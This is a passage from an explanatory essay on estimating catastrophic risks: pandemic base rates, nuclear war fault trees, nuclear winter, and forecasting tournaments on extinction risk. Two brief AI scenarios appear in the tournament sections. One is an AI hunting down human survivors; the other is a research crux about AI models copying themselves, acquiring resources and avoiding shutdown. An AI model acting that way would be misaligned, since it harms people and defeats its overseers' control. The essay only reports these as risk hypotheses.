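Cirillo and Taleb's list gives a similar rate. Five of its epidemics since 541 seem to meet the standard.

| Epidemic | Deaths in the list | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian, 541–542 | 62.5 million | 29% |
| Black Death, 1331–1353 | 137.5 million | 35% |
| Smallpox in Mexico, 1520 | 6.5 million | 1.4% |
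| Cocoliztli in Mexico, 1545–1548 | 10 million | 2.2% |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 58.5 million | 3% |

Five events in about 1,480 years is a rate of 0.34% per year. Counting from 1500 gives 0.58%, and counting from 1600 gives 0.24%, because the influenza is the only one of the five since then. The teams disagreed about which period to use, and the record cannot resolve the disagreement.

The teams also had reasons to depart from the base rate. Antibiotics, vaccines, disease surveillance and better general health make mass deaths less likely. One team pointed out that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no immunity to a disease that was already common elsewhere, as smallpox did in the Americas. Now that travel has spread most human diseases around the world, such a disaster would need a new pathogen. But travel also spreads a new pathogen faster, populations are ageing, and climate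 change and new land use may bring people into contact with more animal diseases. Most forecasters judged that the risk from natural pathogens had fallen overall. That seems right, but their reasons aren't enough to estimate by how much. The base rate also doesn't cover engineered pathogens, which have no comparable record.

A power law can extend the forecast from events that kill 1% of humanity to those that kill 10%, the threshold for a global catastrophe. With α between 0.6 and 0.7, an epidemic that kills at least 1% has a 20% to 25% chance of reaching 10%. The chance of a natural pandemic on that scale by 2100 would then be about 5% to 7%, without accounting for modern medicine. Two of the five epidemics in the table killed more than 10% of humanity, which would suggest a higher figure, but their medieval death tolls are highly uncertain.

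In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended their curve much further. They estimated that if a vaccine takes a year to arrive, a pandemic that kills most of humanity now has a return period of less than 12,000 years, which implies a chance of more than 0.8% per century. The most intense epidemic in their data killed 5.7 people per 1,000 per year, and killing most of humanity in a year would take one about 90 times as intense. There are no epidemics in between with which to check whether the curve continues that far or bends down first.

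## Nuclear war, estimated as a chain of events

No country has used a nuclear weapon against another nuclear-armed country, so researchers have no past cases from which to estimate the probability of such a war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, note that one nuclear war in 72 years gives a base rate of 1 in 72 per year, but they advise against relying on it. That war is a poor guide to the next because the United States developed the bomb during the Second World War and used it when nobody could retaliate, and neither condition will recur.

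The usual alternative is to break the path to nuclear war into steps. Some of these steps, such as false alarms and international crises, have happened often enough to count, even though none has ended in a nuclear attack.

### A small tree

An *event tree* is a diagram that splits a catastrophe into successive steps, each with a probability given the steps before it. It begins with an initiating event that happens at some yearly rate, λ, and it branches according to whether matters then get worse. With three further steps, the yearly rate of the worst outcome is

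λ × P₁ × P₂ × P₃.

Baum and colleagues describe how the engineer Martin Hellman used a tree like this in 2008 to estimate the probability of a war between the United States and Russia that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He counted three possible initiating events in 50 years (the Cuban missile crisis, President Reagan's threat of a new naval blockade of Cuba, and NATO's missile defences in eastern Europe), or 0.06 per year. One of the three became a full crisis, so P₁ is 0.33. P₂ is the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in such a crisis, and P₃ is the chance that a full-scale war follows. There is no historical figure for either, so Hellman let each range from 0.1 to 0.5. The table uses 0.3 for both.

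| How far events go | Calculation | Rate per year | About once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| No full crisis | 0.06 × 0.67 | 4.0% | 25 years |
| Crisis, but no nuclear weapon used | 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.7 | 1.4% | 70 years |
| Nuclear weapon used, but no full-scale war | 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.42% | 240 years |
| Full-scale war | 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.18% | 560 years |

A constant 0.18% chance per year gives a 16% chance of full-scale war in a century. If P₂ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the chance falls to 6%, and if P₂ is 0.5, it rises to 26%. If both unknown steps vary over Hellman's range, the chance is between 2% and 39%.

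Even the steps based on historical data use very little of it. Multiplying 0.06 by 0.33 gives one crisis in 50 years. Counting six initiating events instead of three would give the same product, because half the share would have become crises. The estimate therefore depends on one crisis and two guesses. The tree is still useful because it shows where the guesses are and how much each one affects the result.

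### War by mistake

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a much more detailed model of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In such a war, one of the two countries wrongly concludes that it is under nuclear attack and launches what its leaders believe is a counterattack. The model leaves out deliberate attacks and unauthorised launches.

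They used a *fault tree*, which starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of conditions that must all hold at once, and adds the rates of routes that could each cause the disaster alone.

Barrett and colleagues based their steps on the procedure at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. A warning from one sensor system leads to a Missile Display Conference, where operators try to explain it. If a different kind of sensor confirms the warning, such as radar after a satellite warning, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident that the threat is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference, which includes the US president. Barrett and colleagues assumed the Russian system works in roughly the same way.

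In a crisis, an alarm from a single kind of sensor may be enough to reach the president. Barrett and colleagues therefore treated any first-level alarm in a crisis as dangerous if operators could not explain it within the *decision time*, the time before incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated counterattack. If the time needed to explain an alarm is exponentially distributed with a mean of y minutes, the chance that it is still unexplained after w minutes is exp(−w/y).

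Suppose a crisis lasts 20 days and each country has first-level alarms at a rate of 149 a year, the middle value in the data. Each country would have about eight alarms during the crisis. If operators need an average of 3.5 minutes to explain an alarm and have 16 minutes, about the central value for Russian leaders facing land-based missiles, each alarm has a 1% chance of remaining unexplained when time runs out. The chance of at least one such alarm among the eight is about 8%. A missile from a submarine close to the coast may leave no decision time, in which case all eight alarms would count as unexplained.

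The main inputs were as follows.

| Input | Values used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a crisis | 0–6%, most likely 2% | Hellman's count |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| First-level alarms per year | 43–255 | American figures, 1977–1983 |
| Second-level alarms per year | 0 or 2 | American figures, 1977–1983 |
| Average time to explain a first-level alarm | 1–6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
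| Chance that leaders launch in a calm period | 1 in 3 on average | One case, in 1995 |
| Chance that leaders launch in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No cases |

In the one case, Russian radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket, and the operators thought it might be a missile from a submarine. President Boris Yeltsin later said that he had activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of no other occasion on which an American or Russian leader had explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a warning.

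To estimate from one case the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch, they first assumed that every value between 0 and 100% was equally likely, which gives an average of 1 in 2. After n false alarms without a launch, the average falls to 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 3 when n is 1. This is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, but with so little data the starting assumption largely determines the answer. Someone who already thought that leaders would almost never launch on a warning alone would get a far lower figure from the same case.

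Barrett and colleagues then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing a new value for each input from its range. The mean probability of inadvertent war was 2% per year and the median was 0.9%. The middle 90% of results fell between 0.02% and 7% per year. Over a century, the chance of war would be 2% at the lower end and more than 99.9% at the upper end.

Periods of calm contributed about half of the mean. If leaders never believe a warning outside a crisis, the mean falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%, but the range widens to between 0.001% and 5%. The model also allows for a terrorist nuclear explosion that looks like the start of an attack by the other country, with rates based on a 2005 survey of security experts. Ordinary false alarms reached the leaders at least ten times as often.

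The estimated risk depends only weakly on the number of alarms. In calm periods, only second-level alarms can reach the leaders. If n of these have occurred in 37 years without a promotion to the highest level, the chance of promotion is about 1/(n + 2) for each. Multiplying this by n/37 alarms a year nearly cancels n and gives about one promotion every 37 years. With a 1 in 3 chance of launch after a promotion, the risk is roughly 0.9% per year, close to the model's 1% for calm periods. This figure depends mainly on the 37 years without a promotion and on Yeltsin's decision. Barrett and colleagues also found that reducing the rate of false alarms lowered the risk by a smaller proportion.

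The years without a war also count against the top of the range. Barrett and colleagues used them only as a check, calculating that 37 such years would be grounds for rejecting a best estimate above 8% per year. Over the longer period from 1975 to 2026, a constant 7% annual rate would have given a 2% to 3% chance of no inadvertent war, compared with 63% at the median rate. Baum and colleagues suggest that the anthropic shadow makes this record look too reassuring, but most nuclear wars would leave many people alive to observe them.

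Other weaknesses could move the estimate either way. The alarm figures are now more than 40 years old, because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. The estimated chance of a crisis is based mostly on the Cold War, so it may be too high. The model also leaves out many ways the system could fail, so the total may be too low. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to specific results than to ranges and overall trends.

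The model is probably more useful for comparing precautions. If one country credibly kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.5%, and if both did, to 0.3%. Lowering the alert level half of the time would instead bring it to 0.7% if one country did it and 0.5% if both did. Moving the submarines reduces the risk by lengthening the decision time. This advantage would remain even if every figure were several times too high, though each government would need a way to verify where the other's submarines were.

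### Fourteen routes to war

An event tree covers only the routes to nuclear war that its designers think of. Baum and colleagues tried to list every route for all nuclear-armed countries and identified 14 scenarios.

In six of the scenarios, a government knows that it is not under nuclear attack and strikes first. Escalation may start from a war in which a nuclear-armed country is a main combatant, a proxy war, or a crisis without fighting, and in each case it may be deliberate or unintended. The other eight scenarios begin with a mistaken belief that a nuclear attack has happened. Four involve a real explosion that was not an act of war: an unauthorised detonation, a terrorist group's bomb, an accident at home, or an accident abroad. The remaining four are false alarms caused by a military exercise, some other event such as a rocket launch, human error, or faulty equipment.

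They then sorted 60 historical incidents into these scenarios. Under accidents at home, for example, they list the bomber that lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. Five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete and covers the United States better than more secretive countries. Some of their classifications are also doubtful. They found no case of an accident on foreign soil, yet they put the 1968 crash of an American bomber at Thule, in Danish-ruled Greenland, under accidents at home. They also omit the 1966 collision that dropped four American hydrogen bombs on and near the Spanish village of Palomares.

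Only three of the 14 scenarios involve deliberate escalation, and Baum and colleagues think this raises questions about the reliability of deterrence, the threat of retaliation meant to prevent an attack. The number of scenarios is weak evidence for that, because splitting false alarms into four types, for example, raises the count without making false alarms more likely.

### What near misses show

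Baum and colleagues did not put probabilities on their scenarios, because that would have meant judging how close each incident came to war, which experts disagree about. They cite a 2014 report for Chatham House, a British research institute, in which Patricia Lewis and colleagues argue that many incidents came quite close. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais, whom they cite by contrast, argues in a 2017 study that no incident since the Second World War came close.

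Even the best-known cases are uncertain. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine, B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov had helped calm the captain, but that they had never been close to launching the torpedo intentionally.

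A near miss raises the estimated rate of initiating events but lowers the estimated chance that one leads to war. Whether an incident should reassure anyone therefore depends on what stopped it from leading to war.

In November 1979, a technician loaded a training tape into a live NORAD computer, which showed a major Soviet attack. Missile crews went on high alert and bombers prepared to take off. Radars and satellites showed no attack, and officers ended their conference after six minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip set off repeated alerts, and other warning systems again showed nothing. The rule requiring confirmation from a second kind of sensor worked both times.

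The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 is less reassuring. A satellite registered sunlight on clouds as an American missile, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to report it. Another officer might have passed the warning on, but Soviet commanders would still have had to find it convincing and then choose to launch, so the size of the danger Petrov averted is unknown. Barrett and colleagues class the event as roughly equivalent to a Threat Assessment Conference that went no further.

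In the more worrying incidents, several checks failed together. Suppose two checks each miss 1 false alarm in 100. If their failures are independent, 1 false alarm in 10,000 will get past both, but if a single fault can disable both, the figure can be close to 1 in 100. In November 1961, American bomber commanders lost contact with their early-warning radar in Greenland, found that the line to NORAD was also dead, and prepared their crews for takeoff. Both lines ran through the same switch in Colorado because AT&T had failed to build the separate circuits it was supposed to provide.

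A crisis can also disable the checks on false warnings. In October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. A satellite had appeared just as a test tape was simulating an attack. The facility that should have told them about the satellite was doing other work because of the Cuban crisis, and the radars that could have checked the warning were not running.

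The incidents therefore support some confidence in the checks during ordinary times, but much less during a crisis, when alarms are more frequent, evidence from a single kind of sensor may be enough, and leaders expect an attack. Few alarms have occurred under those conditions, and data from calm years can't replace the missing data.

### From warheads to famine

Researchers use a second chain of events to estimate how many people a nuclear war would kill. The warheads set cities on fire, the fires send soot into the stratosphere, the soot blocks sunlight, the Earth cools, harvests fail and people starve. Scientists first warned of this cooling, called *nuclear winter*, in the 1980s. Each estimate in the chain is calculated from the one before, so an error in the amount of soot affects the estimated number of deaths.

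In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues modelled the chain of events from the soot onwards for six hypothetical nuclear wars. According to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, the surface cooled by 1 to 16°C, and the effects could last a decade or more. The table shows three of the six wars, and its last column gives the number of people who would have no food at the end of the second year.

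| War | Soot in the atmosphere | Fall in calories produced | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest version | 5 million tonnes | 7% over five years | About 250 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest version | 47 million tonnes | Up to 50% | About 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 150 million tonnes | 90% after three to four years | More than 5 billion |

News coverage focused on the total deaths, more than 2 billion after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia, as in CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*. The 2 billion figure applies only to the larger versions of the India-Pakistan war. The smallest version, with about 100 weapons, would kill well under a tenth of humanity even if everyone without food died.

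These totals depend heavily on what people do after the war. Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade would stop as governments kept food for their own citizens. Most deaths in the smallest war follow from that assumption, because a 7% fall in calories would probably starve few people if everyone shared it. They did assume that people would eat some biofuel crops and waste less food, and in some versions that people would also eat crops now fed to livestock. If trade continued and people quickly adopted other foods, many or even all of the famine deaths might be avoidable. That is an optimistic limit, since it requires extensive cooperation just after a nuclear war.

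Another assumption makes the totals too low. According to a chart caption in Rutgers University's *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production*, the food goes to as many people as it can keep physically active, and everyone else gets none. No real country would divide its food that way. If people shared food more evenly, many would slowly starve on rations that could have kept a smaller number alive.

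Deepak Ray, a food researcher at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American that the study was a useful step. But he said reality is more nuanced than its national production figures, because regions within a country grow different crops for different purposes.

### How high the soot rises

The main scientific dispute is about an earlier link in the chain, from burning cities to soot in the stratosphere. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Soot above the weather, at about 12 km, can stay there for years, and sunlight heats it and lifts it higher.

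In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and others had earlier estimated that such a war would put 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere. Reisner's group simulated the fires themselves. They got a similar amount of soot, about 3.7 million tonnes, but very little of it rose above 12 km, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

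When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly at high altitude, their climate model gave roughly the same cooling as Robock's. So the two groups agree on much of the climate physics but disagree about how much soot the fires would send that high.

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the Los Alamos group had modelled an area like an American suburb, with far less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and had ended the simulation after 40 minutes. Reisner's group answered that more fuel would not change the conclusion. In 2020, scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the climate effect depended strongly on how much fuel they assumed. Observations of large forest fires confirm that sunlight can lift smoke through the stratosphere, but they don't show how much soot a burning city would send there.

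Robock's figure for the smaller war is closer to an upper estimate than a central one, because it depends on fires that burn intensely and lift most of their soot high into the atmosphere. But the Los Alamos result can't be applied to a war between the United States and Russia, because both countries have many more weapons, most of them several times as powerful, which could start much larger fires.

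In 2021 the US Congress ordered a review, which a National Academies committee published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee considered four scenarios, from a single detonation to larger exchanges, but left out radioactive fallout. It found major uncertainties and data gaps at each stage of the chain, and recommended that government agencies support projects to compare the models. Such projects could test the rival fire simulations on the same city with the same fuel.

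At the launch, the National Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That would help in estimating the overall risk, since the published death tolls come from a few chosen scenarios with no probabilities attached. Four months later, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) still described scientists as divided. The United Nations has also set up a 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, whose full report is due in 2027.

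### Mass death without extinction

The size of a future war depends partly on how many weapons exist. Barrett notes in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that the American and Russian arsenals have shrunk since their Cold War peaks. Nine countries still have about 12,000 warheads in total, and the United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of them. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. China's arsenal is growing quickly, which adds possible wars that Barrett and colleagues' model doesn't cover.

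Xia and colleagues estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would directly kill about 360 million people, or 4% of the present world population. By that estimate, the blasts and fires alone would not reach the threshold of a tenth of humanity. The war would be a global catastrophe by that definition only if enough more people died from cold, hunger, fallout, disease and the breakdown of trade.

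Extinction is much less likely, because some countries far from the fighting could still grow food. Most of the likely targets are in the northern hemisphere. In simulations by Xia and colleagues, food losses are worst at middle and high latitudes, but Australia could feed its people even after the largest war simulated, mainly on wheat that tolerates the cooler weather. The soot would also clear eventually. Humanity survived the eruption of Toba, which may have cooled the Earth by a similar amount.

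Some researchers take extinction seriously. Barrett and colleagues, citing work from 1983, list it as a possible result of a large war. The soot would heat the stratosphere and destroy much of the ozone layer, so more ultraviolet light would reach the ground once the sky cleared. Xia told Rutgers University that scientists still need to understand how this would affect food supplies. Hungry survivors might also fight further wars. These dangers could greatly increase the death toll, but to cause extinction they would have to kill everyone, including people in isolated places with enough food.

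## Asking experts and forecasters

When researchers have no base rate or chain of events to work from, they can ask people for estimates. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting probability judgements from specialists. The procedure needs structure because people's answers depend on how a question defines the event, what they have just read and whether anyone has challenged their reasoning.

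### The Oxford survey of 2008

The best-known early survey had little of that structure. For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked people at a conference in Oxford, mostly academics who studied one or more of the risks, for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
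|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

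Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to rely on these results. They excluded blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. They also expected the usual biases, since people tend to give a higher total probability when a question splits an event into detailed cases, and to think an event likely when examples come easily to mind. The report doesn't include the number of respondents. People who attend a conference on catastrophes also probably worry about them more than most.

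The median respondent gave a 60% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people by 2100. COVID-19 did so within 12 years, if its origin was natural. The estimate was low even by the record available in 2008. Four pandemics in the previous 90 years (influenza in 1918, 1957 and 1968, and HIV) had each killed about a million people or more, and that base rate implies a chance well above 90% by 2100.

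The respondents also thought that superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, were equally likely to end humanity. The much larger exercise in 2022 did not report results for nanotechnology separately. The results of such surveys partly reflect what a community is worried about at the time.

### The 2022 tournament

By 2020 the most widely quoted estimates came from Ord's *The Precipice* and were one philosopher's judgement. The economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock wanted a large group to make forecasts based on exact definitions. Their Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants.

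About half the participants were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or another relevant field. The others were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Tetlock had identified them in earlier tournaments by their answers, over a year or two, to questions such as who would win a foreign election. Hadshar's summary, written with the Institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists, but it also records answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

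The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as an event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Despite its name, the tournament included no forecasts of existential catastrophes that leave many people alive, such as a permanent tyranny.

Rodriguez and Harris (2024) describe the four stages in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. In the third stage, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants also had to explain their reasoning, and wrote more than five million words.

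An ordinary forecasting tournament pays people for accurate forecasts. This fails for extinction by 2100, because the answer comes too late and nobody could collect the prize for predicting it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) proposed adding *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The tournament used it for questions about dates after 2030, and also paid for accuracy on short-run questions and for persuasive explanations.

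Suppose the specialists' median estimate for the probability of some disaster is 3% and the superforecasters' is 0.4%. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who believes the probability is 10% gets a high score if they correctly predict both medians, and a low score if they expect everyone else to agree with them. The hope is that people who understand the arguments well enough to predict others' estimates are also better judges of the risk. Hadshar reports some evidence that people with higher reciprocal scores tend to be more accurate on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for long-run ones. If most forecasters share a mistake, the method rewards people for predicting the mistaken estimate.

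### The forecasts

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. Hadshar's summary gives superforecasters' medians for every threat, but specialists' medians only for AI. The specialists' totals and their figures for nuclear war and natural hazards come from Karger's interview. For each threat, "specialists" means people who work on that threat, and for the totals it means specialists of every kind.

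| Threat | Catastrophe, specialists | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | – | 4% | 0.5% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | 0.8% | – | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | – | 1% | – | 0.0018% |
| Asteroids, solar flares and other non-human causes | – | 0.05% | 0.004% | 0.0043% |

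The median specialist put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did, and the risk from nuclear war about seven times as high. These specialist medians come from very few people, about 30 for AI and, as Karger recalls, only about ten for nuclear war.

The superforecasters considered nuclear war the most likely cause of a catastrophe and AI the most likely cause of extinction. In *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander suggests this is because nuclear war and disease would probably miss some bunkers and remote islands, whereas an AI could deliberately hunt down the survivors. The superforecasters also thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Ord, by contrast, gave engineered pandemics 33 times the existential risk of nuclear war, though he used a broader definition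 of catastrophe and a later end date, 2120.

The two groups nearly agreed about natural hazards such as asteroids, which have the best historical data. Karger takes this as evidence that specialists don't exaggerate every danger. But both groups could still be wrong. Rougier and colleagues' rate for super-eruptions implies a chance of nearly 0.5% by 2100, ten times the superforecasters' figure for catastrophes from all non-human causes combined. Both figures can be right only if a super-eruption has at most about a one in ten chance of killing a tenth of humanity, which nobody has established.

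Alexander reports that specialists' final forecast for a natural pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity by 2100 was 8%, and superforecasters' was 4%. Both are well below the roughly 20% that the historical base rate implies, but Alexander considers them reasonable given modern medicine. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance of a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. This is a quarter of their 4% forecast, about the ratio that a power law would give.

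The pathogen figures in the table have a weaker basis than the others. The Institute's funders worried that discussing pathogen attacks might spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers left the questions about them out of the main tournament and asked them once, without debate, in a survey afterwards. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) nevertheless treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for biological catastrophes, while warning that they may be wrong.

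The superforecasters' estimates are also less consistent at very low probabilities. Their median extinction risks for the separate threats add up to about 0.5%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Medians need not add up, and some forecasters may have had other threats in mind. The difference is proportionally much smaller for catastrophes, where the sum is 8% and the overall figure is 9%.

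### Four months of argument

Neither group persuaded the other to change its forecasts much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) consider this puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, who revise their probabilities in proportion to the evidence and so should usually move closer together as they share what they know. The researchers suggest that the participants instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they were less likely to be embarrassed by the result.

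The paper's evidence is that people strongly convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone who honestly believes that AI will become dangerous only after it passes a threshold decades from now would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run. The explanation also doesn't favour the superforecasters, who were just as hard to persuade.

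Participants gave more practical reasons. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and that the discussion produced little after the first couple of weeks. He met nobody with much expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, other participants said they had waited more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous users. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

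A smaller follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, with 22 people who disagreed about AI, removed many of these obstacles. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each and by the end largely understood one another's arguments, but hardly converged. Poor discussion therefore can't fully explain the disagreement.

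The follow-up also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. On average, even the best crux would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. For example, the sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they saw only about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030, so they expected to learn little from waiting.

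Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the death of half of humanity, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. Karger also thinks the two groups disagree about how fragile the world is. The original tournament gives some support for this, since people with high estimates of the risk from AI tended to have high estimates for nuclear war and disease too.

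### Thirty-eight questions with answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. (The total of 172 is higher than McCluskey's 59, probably because it treats each date as a separate question.) That September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the forecasts with what had happened. The resolved questions covered AI progress, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

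Superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been near the third percentile of tournament participants.

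Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025).

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
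| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists expected faster technological change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

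Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no catastrophe will also appear accurate until one happens, so this result doesn't show that simple extrapolation is a good guide to extinction risk.

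### Whom to trust

The usual argument for trusting the superforecasters on long-run questions is that they have a good record on short-run ones. The 2025 results weaken that argument. The superforecasters were no more accurate overall than the specialists, and across all participants, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about any long-run risk.

The lack of correlation doesn't show that the long-run estimates are equally good. Most of the resolved questions were about technology or ordinary trends, and skill at those may have little to do with skill at judging extinction risk. There was little earlier evidence either way. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range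 forecasting.

The superforecasters' errors about AI count against their low estimate of AI risk, since slow progress was one of the reasons people gave for low estimates. But the estimate stays low even when the superforecasters assume fast progress. In a follow-up survey reported by Hadshar, superforecasters and specialists estimated the risk on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, which could cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what such systems would do. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Institute asked some of the participants again, and most kept their forecasts.

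Reciprocal scoring seems to favour the lower figures. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI. The top-scoring fifth of specialists gave 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI specialists, but that group contained only five people. Superforecasters outscored specialists only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community who have often discussed forecasts together, so their higher scores may be weak evidence of better judgement about the risk.

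Humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about which group judged the risk from AI better. The specialists gave humanity a 97% chance of avoiding extinction from AI until then and the superforecasters gave it 99.6%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Bostrom judges that AI has reached general intelligence, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The answers may improve the evidence on AI progress, but they can't settle how likely extinction is.

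Neither the experts nor the forecasters have yet earned enough trust to justify ignoring the other group. Any range for the probability of extinction from AI should include both 0.4% and 3%, though the truth could lie outside it. Both groups see a sizeable chance of some global catastrophe by 2100, 9% or 20%, and this agreement is more useful because many decisions would be the same at either figure.

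### Very small probabilities

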